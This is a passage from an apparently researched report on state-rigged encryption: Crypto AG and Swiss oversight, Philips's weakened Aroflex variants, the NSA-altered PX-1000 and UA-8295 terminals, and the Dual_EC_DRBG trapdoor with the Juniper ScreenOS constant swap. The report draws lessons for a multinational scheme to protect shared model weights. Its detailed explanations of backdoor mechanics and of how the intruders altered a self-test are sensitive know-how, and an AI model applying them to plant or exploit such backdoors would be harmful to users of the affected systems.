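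### What Swiss intelligence kept from the police

The Swiss federal police reopened their inquiries in March 1994. Of the 21 people they questioned, only two could report manipulation first-hand. The police noticed hints that Crypto AG made two grades of encryption, but they could trace its ownership no further than a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In 1997, two years after their final report, they sent the company a letter it had requested summarising the fruitless investigation.

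The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, yet it told the police that it had no evidence of this. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the service had put its access to intelligence and its good relations with the Americans ahead of the law, without the authority to do so.

Crypto Museum's *Omnisec* reports that, according to the leaked papers, Swiss military officials assured the CIA that they could make any official investigation find no manipulation and could handle four of the five university cryptographers who might be asked to help. This is the CIA's record of what the officials promised. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police, but intelligence officers could have misled the police without any politician's help.

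The committee began its inquiry in February 2020, when the story broke, and drew on files that Swiss intelligence had stored. The files showed that the service had collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the weak machines itself. In the early 2000s, it obtained this information with American consent. The committee regarded that as intelligence cooperation, which made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did.

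Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any one time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused even to accept a written note on the subject. The service first told a defence minister, Viola Amherd, in August 2019, when journalists were already investigating. The CIA history claims that a member of Crypto AG's board had told an earlier minister, Kaspar Villiger. Villiger told the committee that he had probably talked to the board member about the company but could not remember learning who owned it.

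In February 2020, the Swiss trade authority filed a criminal complaint over possibly false export declarations, and police seized nearly 400 devices from two successor companies. In May 2021, the government told parliament's intelligence oversight body, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, that federal prosecutors had closed the case. The prosecutors assumed that the exported machines were weak and that intelligence services had exploited them, but found that Swiss cooperation with those services had rested on a sufficient legal basis since 2002. The government added that hardly any foreign state had reacted to the revelations, though it had an interest in playing them down. If its account is right, a supplier state can be exposed without much damage to its diplomatic relations.

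The most worrying finding for foreign buyers is legal. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation held that Swiss law still allowed the country's intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to spy abroad. It recommended that the defence ministry inform the cabinet of such operations and that the cabinet set criteria for when to decide on them itself, but it did not ask for a ban.

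### The case for buying at home

Every check that the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation knew of indicated that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The committee credited much of this to Switzerland's ability to test the equipment and even influence its design, which it had because the company developed and built the machines in the country. It argued that a government has almost no influence over a foreign supplier's trustworthiness. It therefore recommended that the Swiss state buy no encryption from abroad, that domestic suppliers let the state control the security-relevant parts of development and production, and that the army keep enough cryptologists to judge the results.

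The agencies had always intended Switzerland to get secure machines, so its receiving them is little evidence that Swiss experts would have caught weak ones.

Omnisec, a second Swiss manufacturer, provides a better test. It was founded in 1987 to take over Gretag's sales to foreign governments. The committee mentioned, without naming the company, that it had sold insecure devices to the federal government, including the intelligence services. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec in November 2020. According to Crypto Museum, SRF concluded that American intelligence had controlled Omnisec too, although the company had always maintained that no intelligence service influenced it. The insecure devices belonged to its OC-500 series, which the bank UBS also bought, according to SecurityWeek. The Swiss authorities noticed the problem only in the mid-2000s, according to Security Boulevard's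 *Second Swiss Firm Said to Be CIA Encryption Puppet* (2020).

Omnisec was a Swiss company with offices a few miles from Zurich, yet it sold insecure equipment to the Swiss government. The committee would also require suppliers to prove that they are Swiss-owned. That rule is sensible, but ownership can be hard to establish. The federal police spent more than a year trying to find out who owned Crypto AG and failed.

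The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that Swiss specialists had identified and repaired weaknesses in several types of device, with considerable help from intelligence service information. The service knew what the rigged algorithms looked like because it had been collecting them to read other countries' messages. The committee considered the ability to check a device inseparable from the ability to break one. When the trade authority asked in March 2020 how it might examine the machines of Crypto AG's successors before export, the government's cybersecurity delegate replied that the work would take a great deal of time and probably yield no reliable answer. Even for the Swiss state, it wasn't realistic without the army's cryptologists, whom the defence ministry refused to lend.

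The advice to buy cipher equipment at home is useful only to a state that already has a cipher industry and codebreakers good enough to supervise it. Most of Crypto AG's customers had neither, so they bought from Switzerland.

The advice is even harder for a coalition to follow. A company is domestic to at most one member, so if nine governments sharing a key all adopted the Swiss rule, they could never agree on a supplier. Each would have to build its own module, and members without the industry to do so would have to drop out or break the rule. Even then, the modules would protect only the nine shares. The members would still need a common machine to open the weights, and it would be foreign to at least eight of them.

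## Philips cipher machines and the rigging of an ally's equipment

States that can't agree on a domestic supplier could have a shared agency test one machine and then all buy it. NATO did this with Aroflex, a cipher machine that the Dutch electronics company Philips developed in the late 1970s. SECAN, the alliance's evaluation agency, approved it, and there is no documented case of anyone breaking it. But Philips also built weakened machines that looked almost the same, and one of these went to Turkey, a NATO member.

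### What SECAN approved

NATO began looking for a successor to an ageing American cipher machine in 1974. Philips entered a Siemens teleprinter with a Philips encryption unit bolted underneath. According to Crypto Museum's *Aroflex*, the contest ended in a draw with a Norwegian machine, and Philips let the Norwegians use its algorithm so the two machines could exchange messages. The United States adopted the Norwegian model, so American messages relied on the same algorithm as those of the other allies, which gave the NSA a good reason to want it strong.

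According to *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), NATO let several governments use Aroflex for their own internal messages but banned commercial sales. Siemens sold other customers a version with a weaker algorithm, the T-1000/CA, which insiders called Beroflex. Philips and TIVC, the Dutch navy's codebreaking centre, each proposed a way to weaken the algorithm. They chose TIVC's because it changed the machine less.

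The algorithm ran on eight custom chips inside a sealed block. Aroflex used the secure OQ4406 chip, while Beroflex used the OQ4407, which had the same pin layout but a completely different circuit. Philips cast the chips in resin and gave them a base that X-rays could not penetrate. Someone who opened the machine and knew what to look for could still tell the blocks apart, because an Aroflex block had one ribbon cable and a Beroflex block had two.

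### Breaking the commercial version

Each Beroflex message began with a partly predictable preamble, which let the codebreakers write equations for the unknown bits inside the machine. Each equation gave the sum of some of these bits as odd (1) or even (0). Jacobs reports that breaking the machine meant finding the solution to one of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) systems, each with 150 equations and about 110 unknowns. Since there were 2²⁴ systems, the codebreakers probably tried every possible value of 24 bits, with each guess turning the rest of the problem into simple equations.

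They could recognise the right guess because its equations would all agree. Suppose it produces the equations x + y = 1, y + z = 0 and x + z = 1. Adding the first two cancels y, since y + y is always even, and leaves x + z = 1, which agrees with the third. A wrong guess might produce x + z = 0 as the third equation, which contradicts the other two. Beroflex provided about 40 more equations than unknowns, so a wrong guess would pass all the checks only about once in a trillion times.

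Cancelling unknowns one by one like this is called Gaussian elimination. It is easy for one system, but an ordinary computer of the time would have needed months for all of them. Philips's research laboratory therefore designed a chip for the job. Each chip handled a 14-by-14 block of entries, and 36 chips together could process a whole system in 150 clock cycles. At a million cycles per second, all 2²⁴ systems took 150 × 2²⁴ ÷ 10⁶ ≈ 2,517 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

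The Dutch magazine Computable reported that Philips made the chips at its factory in Nijmegen. The Dutch sold the finished device to the Americans and European partners. According to the CIA's internal history, the NSA and Germany's ZfCh were "forced to procure" the device because they could not exploit the cipher machine without it.

Opponents without the device had much less success. In 1982 or 1983, the KGB and the East German Stasi obtained a T-1000/CA that had disappeared from an exhibition. A Stasi department later spent 30 per cent of its capacity on the machine, partly searching for revealing radio emissions, but failed to break it. A customer testing its own Beroflex would probably have done no better.

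### Allies on the readable list

Six NATO members lost their exemption from Crypto AG's readable machines. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA first removed Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey from the list of countries allowed secure ones, then Portugal and Belgium. By the late 1980s, all six were among the NSA's targets. The date of each removal is unclear, but Italy was already complaining about a readable machine in 1976, so its exemption can't have lasted long.

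The BND wanted allies to keep getting the secure version, while the NSA preferred to sell everyone machines whose messages it could read. Joint ownership let the Germans object, but it did not stop the Americans from finding another manufacturer.

### The machine for Turkey

Turkey had genuine Aroflex machines for its NATO messages. For its internal messages it used French random-tape machines, which are secure only if nobody reuses the tape. Turkey ran its tapes in a loop, starting a few steps further along each time, so many foreign services, including TIVC, could read these internal messages.

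Accounts differ on what happened when Turkey looked for a replacement in the 1980s. Jacobs reports that it approached Crypto AG and that the company's secret owners disagreed about whether to sell it rigged machines. Crypto Museum reports that Turkey planned to order more Aroflex machines than NATO work required and use the rest for diplomacy. When NATO rules prevented this, Turkey rejected the T-1000/CA, probably because it suspected a weakness. Siemens declined to make a special version, since Philips controlled the algorithm.

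In both accounts, the Americans then turned to Philips, which agreed to help. Cees Jansen, a former leading cryptographer at Philips, admitted in 2020 that he had altered the Turkish machines. According to Argos' *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices*, the assignment came from the Dutch security service and American intelligence. Philips had a commercial reason to comply. Its biographer, Marcel Metze, said in NL Times' *Dutch Army using NSA, Philips phones* (2014) that the company had no chance of getting orders from NATO countries without the NSA.

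Philips modified a Beroflex for Turkey so that its output had the telltale pattern of a genuine Aroflex. The modified machine also had the Aroflex's model number, UA-8116, with a different suffix, whereas the ordinary commercial version was the UA-8134. Turkey began using the modified machine in mid-1988. The Dutch decryption device did not work on it, but by then faster computers could break it by other means.

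The disguise mattered because some customers could recognise a Beroflex. When Philips demonstrated one to Chinese buyers in Hong Kong, they saw from its output that it was not an Aroflex and asked for an Aroflex instead. Philips engineers then disguised a Beroflex for China too, although that version never went into production.

If Turkey had entered the same key into its old and new machines and found that the output differed, there would have been an innocent explanation, because Philips gave each country a slightly different algorithm for diplomatic traffic, supposedly so that customers could not read each other's messages. SECAN's approval did not show that Turkey's machines were secure either. Like the approvals that the EU now issues for cipher products, it applied to the design that the evaluators had examined, and Turkey received a different one.

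Few people knew about the Turkish machine. The CIA kept the details from the BND, and German codebreakers could not read Turkish diplomatic traffic for the rest of the Cold War. The Dutch agency responsible for protecting government communications had arranged the work with Philips but told TIVC nothing for several years. When European partners asked TIVC about the unfamiliar messages coming out of Turkey, TIVC could not explain them either. Officials of a supplier state can therefore vouch for a product in good faith while another office in the same government is rigging it.

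### How the Maximator alliance shared weaknesses

The BND objected to selling rigged machines to allies, but it told some allies how to exploit the machines that others had bought. It did this through Maximator, an alliance that Denmark, Sweden and Germany formed in 1976 to intercept and decrypt foreign messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The alliance remained secret until Jacobs described it in 2020.

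The members gave each other the algorithms of rigged machines but usually left each country to work out its own attack. This is common practice among intelligence agencies, because an agency that decrypts messages itself is harder to mislead with invented ones. The members often used correlation attacks, which work on the three-register machine described earlier. Academic researchers published the technique only in the late 1980s, so a customer's cryptologists could not have looked it up when these machines were new.

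The partners in the Maximator alliance learned how the machines worked, but not that the CIA and BND owned Crypto AG. Belgium was outside the alliance and bought weakened Crypto AG machines. Both Maximator and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could read Belgium's messages. Belgium also replaced its secure Aroflex machines with Beroflex for diplomatic traffic, apparently by choice.

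Seven of the nine keyholders in Forethought's proposal belong to one of these two alliances. The other two are Japan and South Korea, and South Korea was on the NSA's target list in the 1980s. If the supplier state shared a weakness with its intelligence partners, several keyholders might know about it while the others still trusted their modules.

### The Falklands War

Argentina's navy and diplomats used Crypto AG's HC-500 machines when the Falklands War began in 1982. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had neglected Argentina and could not read the encrypted messages. A Dutch source with direct involvement told Jacobs that a TIVC specialist travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, but left the British to work out how to break the encryption.

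A BND author wrote instead that Britain had naturally obtained the method from the Americans, while Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ asked both alliances and that the Dutch answered first. In any case, Britain had not received the method from the NSA before the war, despite their close partnership.

At some point during the war, Argentina realised that the British were reading its messages. Ted Rowlands, a British MP, had revealed this in the House of Commons on 3 April, although Dutch intelligence officials also tell a story about documents captured from a British pilot. Argentina had not found the flaw in its machines and could not replace them quickly, so it changed its keys every hour instead of every three days. This made codebreaking much harder, because an hour's traffic might not contain enough text for the attack.

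### The PX-1000

An attacker can recover a PX-1000Cr key from 17 characters of an encrypted message, so changing keys every hour would have done little to protect users. Text Lite, a small company in Amsterdam, developed the original PX-1000, a pocket terminal for sending text over a telephone line, and Philips marketed it to small businesses and journalists. It encrypted messages with DES, then the American standard cipher, which has a 56-bit key.

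In 1983 the NSA asked Philips to replace DES with an algorithm the NSA would supply. Crypto Museum's *PX-1000* reports that Philips bought up 12,000 devices and 20,000 memory chips, then sold them to an apparent NSA front company for 16.6 million guilders (about €7.5 million). Jacobs puts the payment at tens of millions of dollars. Text Lite's engineers suspected that the new algorithm would give the NSA a backdoor. They supervised its installation but found no evidence of one.

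The device's program was stored on a single memory chip, so the cipher could be replaced by swapping the chip. The new cipher had a 64-bit key, which made it look stronger than DES. Crypto Museum's *PX-1000Cr algorithm* describes four shift registers, with 27, 29, 31 and 32 cells, whose output passes through a lookup table. The device stored seven-bit characters in eight-bit bytes, and the spare bit was normally 0, so each encrypted character revealed one bit of the keystream. Crypto Museum also concluded that only 32 of the 64 key bits mattered, which makes a search for the key about four billion times shorter.

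Brücker's 2014 student thesis, *Government intervention on consumer crypto hardware*, found that the original device used DES correctly but did not determine how strong its replacement was. Marsiske settled the question in *NSA's Backdoor of the PX1000-Cr* (2022) by rewriting the whole cipher as equations between single bits and giving them to a general-purpose solver. The solver needed only the 17 encrypted characters and found the key in under four seconds on a laptop. Each missing character doubles the number of possible keys, so ten characters leave 128 candidates. The same method does not work on DES.

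Marsiske used software that did not exist in the 1980s, and nobody outside the NSA knows how the agency broke the cipher. No one demonstrated the weakness publicly until 2022, even though the program had no protection against copying.

Dutch anti-apartheid activists helping Nelson Mandela's ANC communicate in secret probably avoided the weak version without analysing it. A man said to have developed the device told them that the original had been withdrawn because its encryption was too strong, and they then managed to find some of the older units.

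### Two ciphers with one version number

The UA-8295, another Philips product, was a military message terminal that Nokia had designed with DES encryption. Crypto Museum's *UA-8295* reports that the NSA asked Philips to sell it worldwide, with DES for NATO customers and an NSA algorithm for everyone else. The activists could tell the old PX-1000 from the new one, but both versions of the UA-8295 had the same model number, and their programs had the same version number, date and size.

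The two programs also had the same checksum, a number calculated from a program's contents to reveal changes. *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* (stf, 2024) compares them and finds most of the changes within about 1,300 bytes. The NSA had also altered a starting value in what appears to be the checksum routine, which would explain why the checksums matched. The new cipher accepted a key of about 80 bits but immediately reduced it to 56 bits. That is still as long as a DES key, and the draft analysis does not find an efficient attack. Crypto Museum's statement that the NSA could break the cipher with relative ease relies on Jansen, who evaluated the cipher for Philips in 1985.

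Users could tell the versions apart by the four letters the terminal displayed after they entered a key, which were meant for checking that the key had been typed correctly. For a key of fifteen As, Crypto Museum's *SBT algorithm* gives KPOD for the original and JJDI for the NSA's version. The test takes seconds, but a buyer needed a terminal known to be genuine, or a trustworthy record of its output, to know which result was genuine. NATO members were supposed to receive the genuine version, as they had once been supposed to receive secure machines from Crypto AG. They could not use the version number on the display to check which version they had.

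## Dual_EC_DRBG and its takeover in Juniper firewalls

Crypto AG and Philips could sell different ciphers to different customers because outsiders rarely saw the algorithms. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, was vulnerable even though it was a published standard, which should be safer because every member of a coalition can have its own mathematicians check it for flaws. The NSA designed this random number generator, and NIST issued it in 2006. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. Two Microsoft researchers warned the public about this in 2007, but companies kept shipping the generator for years. In 2012 intruders broke into the American company Juniper Networks and replaced one of the constants in its firewalls with their own.

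### How the trapdoor works

A generator of this kind starts from a small amount of true randomness and expands it into as many random-looking bits as the device needs. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it at each step to compute an output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs.

Two devices setting up an encrypted connection send each other unencrypted random numbers, called nonces, to make each session different. Each device often uses the same generator for its nonces and its secret keys, so a safe generator has to prevent an eavesdropper from working out its state from a nonce.

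Dual EC does this with points on an elliptic curve. Each point is a pair of coordinates (x, y) that satisfies the curve's equation, and a fixed rule adds two points to give a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives the multiple sP. Computing sP is easy, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, and writes x(…) for a point's first coordinate. From a state s, the generator computes:

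- output = x(sQ), without its top 16 bits
- next state s′ = x(sP)

There is always a number d such that P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d and has worked out the point sQ from an output can multiply that point by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The first coordinate of sP is the next state, so the eavesdropper needs only one output and doesn't need to know s.

Finding d from P and Q requires solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which the generator's security depends. Whoever chooses the constants can avoid this by picking d first and calculating one point from the other.

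Powers modulo 23 (the remainder after dividing by 23) behave in the same way and are easier to follow. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so that P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. From state 7 the output is 5⁷ = 17 and the next state is 10⁷ = 14. The holder of d sees only the 17 and cubes it, which also gives 14, because (5⁷)³ = (5³)⁷ = 10⁷. The trick works again at every later step:

| Secret state | Public output | Next state | Calculation by the holder of d |
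|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5⁷ = 17 | 10⁷ = 14 | 17³ = 14 |
| 14 | 5¹⁴ = 13 | 10¹⁴ = 12 | 13³ = 12 |
| 12 | 5¹² = 18 | 10¹² = 13 | 18³ = 13 |

Without d, an eavesdropper has to find which power of 5 gives 17. That takes at most 22 guesses in this example, but the real state is a 256-bit number.

The attacker can find the 16 missing bits by trying every possibility. A full coordinate has 32 bytes, of which the generator reveals 30, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to complete it. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) notes that about half of these belong to no point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two mirror-image points, but both lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one. That leaves about 32,768 candidates. The attacker multiplies each by d, calculates what the generator would produce next,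 and compares the result with what the device sent.

Each additional discarded bit would double the attacker's work. If the standard had discarded much more of each output, the trapdoor would have been impractical to use, though the generator would have been slower.

Any sufficiently good codebreaker could break the encryption of Crypto AG's weakened machines, as the agencies learned when Cuba began to read the machines' traffic. Dual EC's trapdoor is useful only to someone who knows d, a property that the NSA calls "nobody but us". Dual EC is an example of kleptography, in which a device's normal-looking output leaks secrets only to the holder of a hidden key. Statistical tests cannot detect the trapdoor, because a Q with a known d looks the same as any other.

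### How the NSA's generator became a standard

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed the generator's history, largely from documents that NIST released after freedom of information requests. They found no document from the time that named the NSA as the generator's source. The standard listed two NIST employees as authors, but one of them, John Kelsey, later confirmed that the NSA had supplied the design. In a draft of the text explaining the generator's security, he had asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" because the mathematics was beyond him.

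The generator reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) before NIST published it. In 2003, ISO had a well-advanced draft standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It attached a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later used, and ISO included the generator in its 2005 standard. Other countries' votes therefore gave little protection against a design from the most technically powerful member.

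In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. The trapdoor requires that private key. Johnson added that Q could have been generated differently, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

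Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom did understand the trapdoor, and described it in a patent application in January 2005, along with ways to use it and to avoid it. The US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense, which recommended against keeping it secret. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard, but hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

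According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same problem to the American standards committee in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably generate their own. NIST added an appendix explaining how to do so but advised against it. Its rules also allowed only the NSA's points in products that needed federal certification, so a company that wanted to sell to the US government could not use the safer option of generating its own.

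Academic cryptographers had also shown before publication that the generator's output was slightly biased, and the generator was very slow. NIST kept it anyway as one of four generators in the standard and revised it in March 2007.

The revision added an extra state update at the end of each request. Its official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone later stole the state. But some users mixed additional input, such as the time, into the generator before each request. In the 2006 version, this often broke the link between an output and the next state, so d no longer helped. The extra update restored the link, although an attacker still had to guess the additional input. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have achieved the official purpose without repairing the trapdoor.

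Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the problem publicly in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting it. NIST declined to withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on classified documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. They described a $250-million-a-year programme meant partly to influence commercial products and standards so that the NSA could exploit them. According to the New York Times, the NSA had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse".

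NIST's records also showed that dozens of commercial software libraries offered Dual EC. It was the default in BSAFE, an RSA Security library that other firms built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said this default had allowed the company to meet government certification requirements, since the federal government and its suppliers made up a growing share of the market.

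NIST advised against using Dual EC in September 2013 and withdrew its support in 2014. It later told Bloomberg, for *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), that it did so because it no longer fully trusted the assumptions behind the algorithm's security. The mathematics had already been public for seven years, and NIST had not found a new flaw.

### The cost of an attack on web encryption

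Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tested how well the trapdoor would work against TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. They did not know d for the NSA's points, so they put their own pair of points into four software libraries and attacked those. The times below are the worst cases on a small cluster with 16 processors:

| Library | Time to recover the generator's state |
|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 0.04 minutes |
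| RSA BSAFE for Java | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | 63 or 183 minutes, depending on which connections the attacker has recorded |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | from about a second to 83 minutes, or longer if the additional input is hard to guess |

These differences come from seemingly minor details. A TLS server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, two short of the generator's full 30-byte output, which makes the attacker's search 65,536 times longer. The C version of BSAFE also sends a session ID that it has just drawn from the same generator, and the random bytes and session ID together always contain a full output.

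Even the slower attacks typically use between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar of electricity per connection, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of these attacks within a minute. An eavesdropper can also record traffic and decrypt it years later.

The certified version of OpenSSL was protected from attacks on Dual EC only by a bug. Its self-test failed whenever someone switched on Dual EC, so the generator could not run, and the researchers had to fix the bug before they could attack the generator. Certification had missed the bug, although anyone who tried to use Dual EC would have found it.

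A 2008 proposal called Extended Random would have made attacks easier by letting TLS devices send longer public random numbers, which would have removed the 65,536-fold penalty. The Department of Defense had asked for the proposal, and an NSA employee co-wrote it. The internet's standards body never adopted it, but the researchers found disabled code for it in the Java version of BSAFE.

It is unclear how many websites were ever exposed. The researchers scanned the internet for a distinctive mark that BSAFE for Java leaves in its connections and found it on only 386 of 8 million servers. Other BSAFE versions lacked that mark, so the scan does not measure total use, but it provides no evidence that much of the web relied on Dual EC.

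### What the evidence proves about the NSA

The mathematics shows that the creator of the constants could have kept d, and the TLS experiments show that anyone with d could have decrypted real connections. This does not prove that the NSA has d, because the agency could have chosen Q without learning d or destroyed d afterwards, and nobody has published the number.

Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, gave an innocent explanation in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He also said that no critic had generated their own constants and shown that the attack worked in real life, but Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had published that demonstration a month earlier.

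George's explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security, which led other people to use the generator. It also does not explain why the NSA stopped Johnson from discussing a safer Q. The inference that the agency deliberately built a trapdoor and kept the key is therefore strong, but it depends on the agency's conduct and on press accounts of leaked memos.

A foreign government could act without settling the question. By August 2007, it was public knowledge that the generator's designer might be able to predict every key, and the same standard contained three other generators without this problem. Buyers therefore had enough information to avoid the product, while Crypto AG's customers never had such information. But a government could use it only if it knew which generator its equipment ran.

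### How Juniper disabled its own safeguard

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between offices as it crosses the internet. According to Bloomberg, the customers included the US military and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies. Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

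Juniper has said only that a customer asked for Dual EC, SecurityWeek reported. Bloomberg identified the customer as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. In their account, the Pentagon made some future contracts conditional on Dual EC, and Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor but gave way to a large customer. But Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that Juniper never sought federal certification for its Dual EC generator, as it would be expected to do if it had added the generator because of government rules.

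After the Snowden reports, Juniper assured its customers that they were safe because it had generated its own Q instead of using the NSA's, and because ScreenOS used Dual EC only to seed a second, older generator called X9.31. If only X9.31's output left the device, even an attacker who knew d would lack the raw Dual EC output needed to use it.

In fact the second generator never ran. X9.31 was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory, eight bytes at a time, while a counter kept track of its progress. The code worked as follows:

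1. The main routine set the counter to 0 and called a second routine to fetch a fresh seed.
2. The seeding routine put 32 bytes of Dual EC output into the same block of memory and left the same counter at 32.
3. The main routine was meant to run X9.31 until the counter reached 32. Since it was already there, the routine skipped X9.31 altogether.
4. The device then used the contents of the block, which were still raw Dual EC output, as its random numbers.

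In the previous version of ScreenOS, the main routine had its own counter and fetched a new seed only once in 10,000 calls. The new version shared the counter and fetched a seed every time. Several experienced researchers knew that the routine probably contained a bug but missed it until Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter. The laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS for federal certification had approved it with X9.31 as its generator and did not notice that X9.31 was not running.

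Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, show that the same release made other changes that helped an attacker. It lengthened the VPN's nonces from 20 bytes to 32. An attack needs at least 26 bytes to be practical, and at 32 the attacker gets a complete output plus two bytes of the next. Those two bytes usually narrow the candidates to between one and three.

ScreenOS also began to generate nonces in advance and store them in a queue. The trapdoor makes it possible to predict later numbers but not earlier ones. Because the device filled the nonce queue first, it usually generated a connection's public nonce before the secret key. An eavesdropper who knew d could therefore decrypt a connection using only that connection's traffic.

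The researchers confirmed this on a device they bought. They installed their own Q, for which they knew d, set up three kinds of VPN connection, and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. One kind used an older protocol with a shared password, which an attacker would also have had to guess. Another mode of the older protocol would have stopped the attack because it encrypts the nonces.

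As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. It is unknown whether they did so deliberately or by mistake, and Juniper has not explained how it produced its Q. Someone may have known the matching d from the beginning.

### The intruder who replaced the constant

By August 2012 Juniper was distributing a version of ScreenOS with a different Q. An intruder had changed the constant in the source code and the expected answer in the device's self-test, so that the test would still pass. The visible output looked as random as before. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q lost access to devices running the new version, and the intruder presumably gained it.

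According to a Bloomberg report based on an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation, the hackers stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. They soon returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed the theft in 2012 but took it for commercial espionage and missed the alteration. Its official updates delivered the hackers' constant to customers for more than three years.

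The hackers later added a hidden administrator password. Bloomberg dates this to 2014, but Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found the password in a release from April 2013.

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code that could let an attacker take administrative control of NetScreen devices and decrypt VPN connections, but it gave few technical details. Outside researchers compared the repaired software with the old version and found the changed constant within days. The repair showed them where to look, an advantage customers had lacked for three years. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) records part of their conversation, including a hint from Ralf-Philipp Weinmann that pointed to the self-test of an elliptic-curve generator.

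The repair restored Juniper's old Q but left Dual EC in place and the second generator unused. Juniper agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

Juniper Networks (2020) attributed the intrusion to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. Bloomberg's sources said the investigation had identified APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. According to CyberScoop, the US government had published no assessment of who was responsible or what they took. Reuters reported in *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (Claims Journal, 2020) that the NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not find it.

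Nobody has publicly identified a victim other than Juniper. According to Fortune (2015), the company said when it announced the breach that it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because an eavesdropper who only records and decrypts traffic leaves no trace on the device.

Juniper insists in its letter that Dual EC neither caused nor aided the intrusion. This may be true of the break-in itself. But once inside, the hackers could make VPN traffic readable by changing a constant and the expected answer to a test. A product without an existing trapdoor would usually have required much larger and more noticeable changes. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped with the analysis, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attackers had found all the hard work already done.

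A "nobody but us" backdoor therefore stays exclusive only while nobody changes the constant. If a supplier state built a similar trapdoor into the modules of a multinational key scheme, a country outside the scheme could take over the trapdoor by breaking into the manufacturer. The supplier state might lose its access without noticing. Its own module would also be at risk if it ran the same software, as the US military's NetScreen devices did.

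### Constants that anyone can check

The designers of a generator can prove that they do not know d. They publish a phrase and put it through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can force to a chosen value, and use that number as the first coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that coordinate, they add a counter to the phrase and try again. Anyone can repeat the calculation. To know d, a dishonest designer would have to pick it first, calculate the matching Q, and then find a phrase that produces that Q, which is not feasible.

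Brown and Vanstone included this method in their 2005 patent application, noting that P must also be verifiable or fixed beforehand. It is essentially the method that Johnson was not allowed to discuss. Juniper could have used it when it replaced the NSA's Q, and Green points out that hashing an English sentence would have been enough. Juniper could then have given its customers evidence in 2013 of how it had generated its Q, rather than only an assurance.

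The method is limited because designers still choose the phrase and can try many. If one constant in a million has a weakness that only they know about, they could test a few million innocent-looking phrases and publish one that produces a weak constant. This would not work against Dual EC, because the chance of hitting a Q with a known d is negligible, but it might work against other algorithms' constants. Nine governments could prevent it by each contributing part of the phrase, provided that they all commit to their parts before anyone reveals one. Otherwise the last to contribute could search for a part that produces a weak constant.

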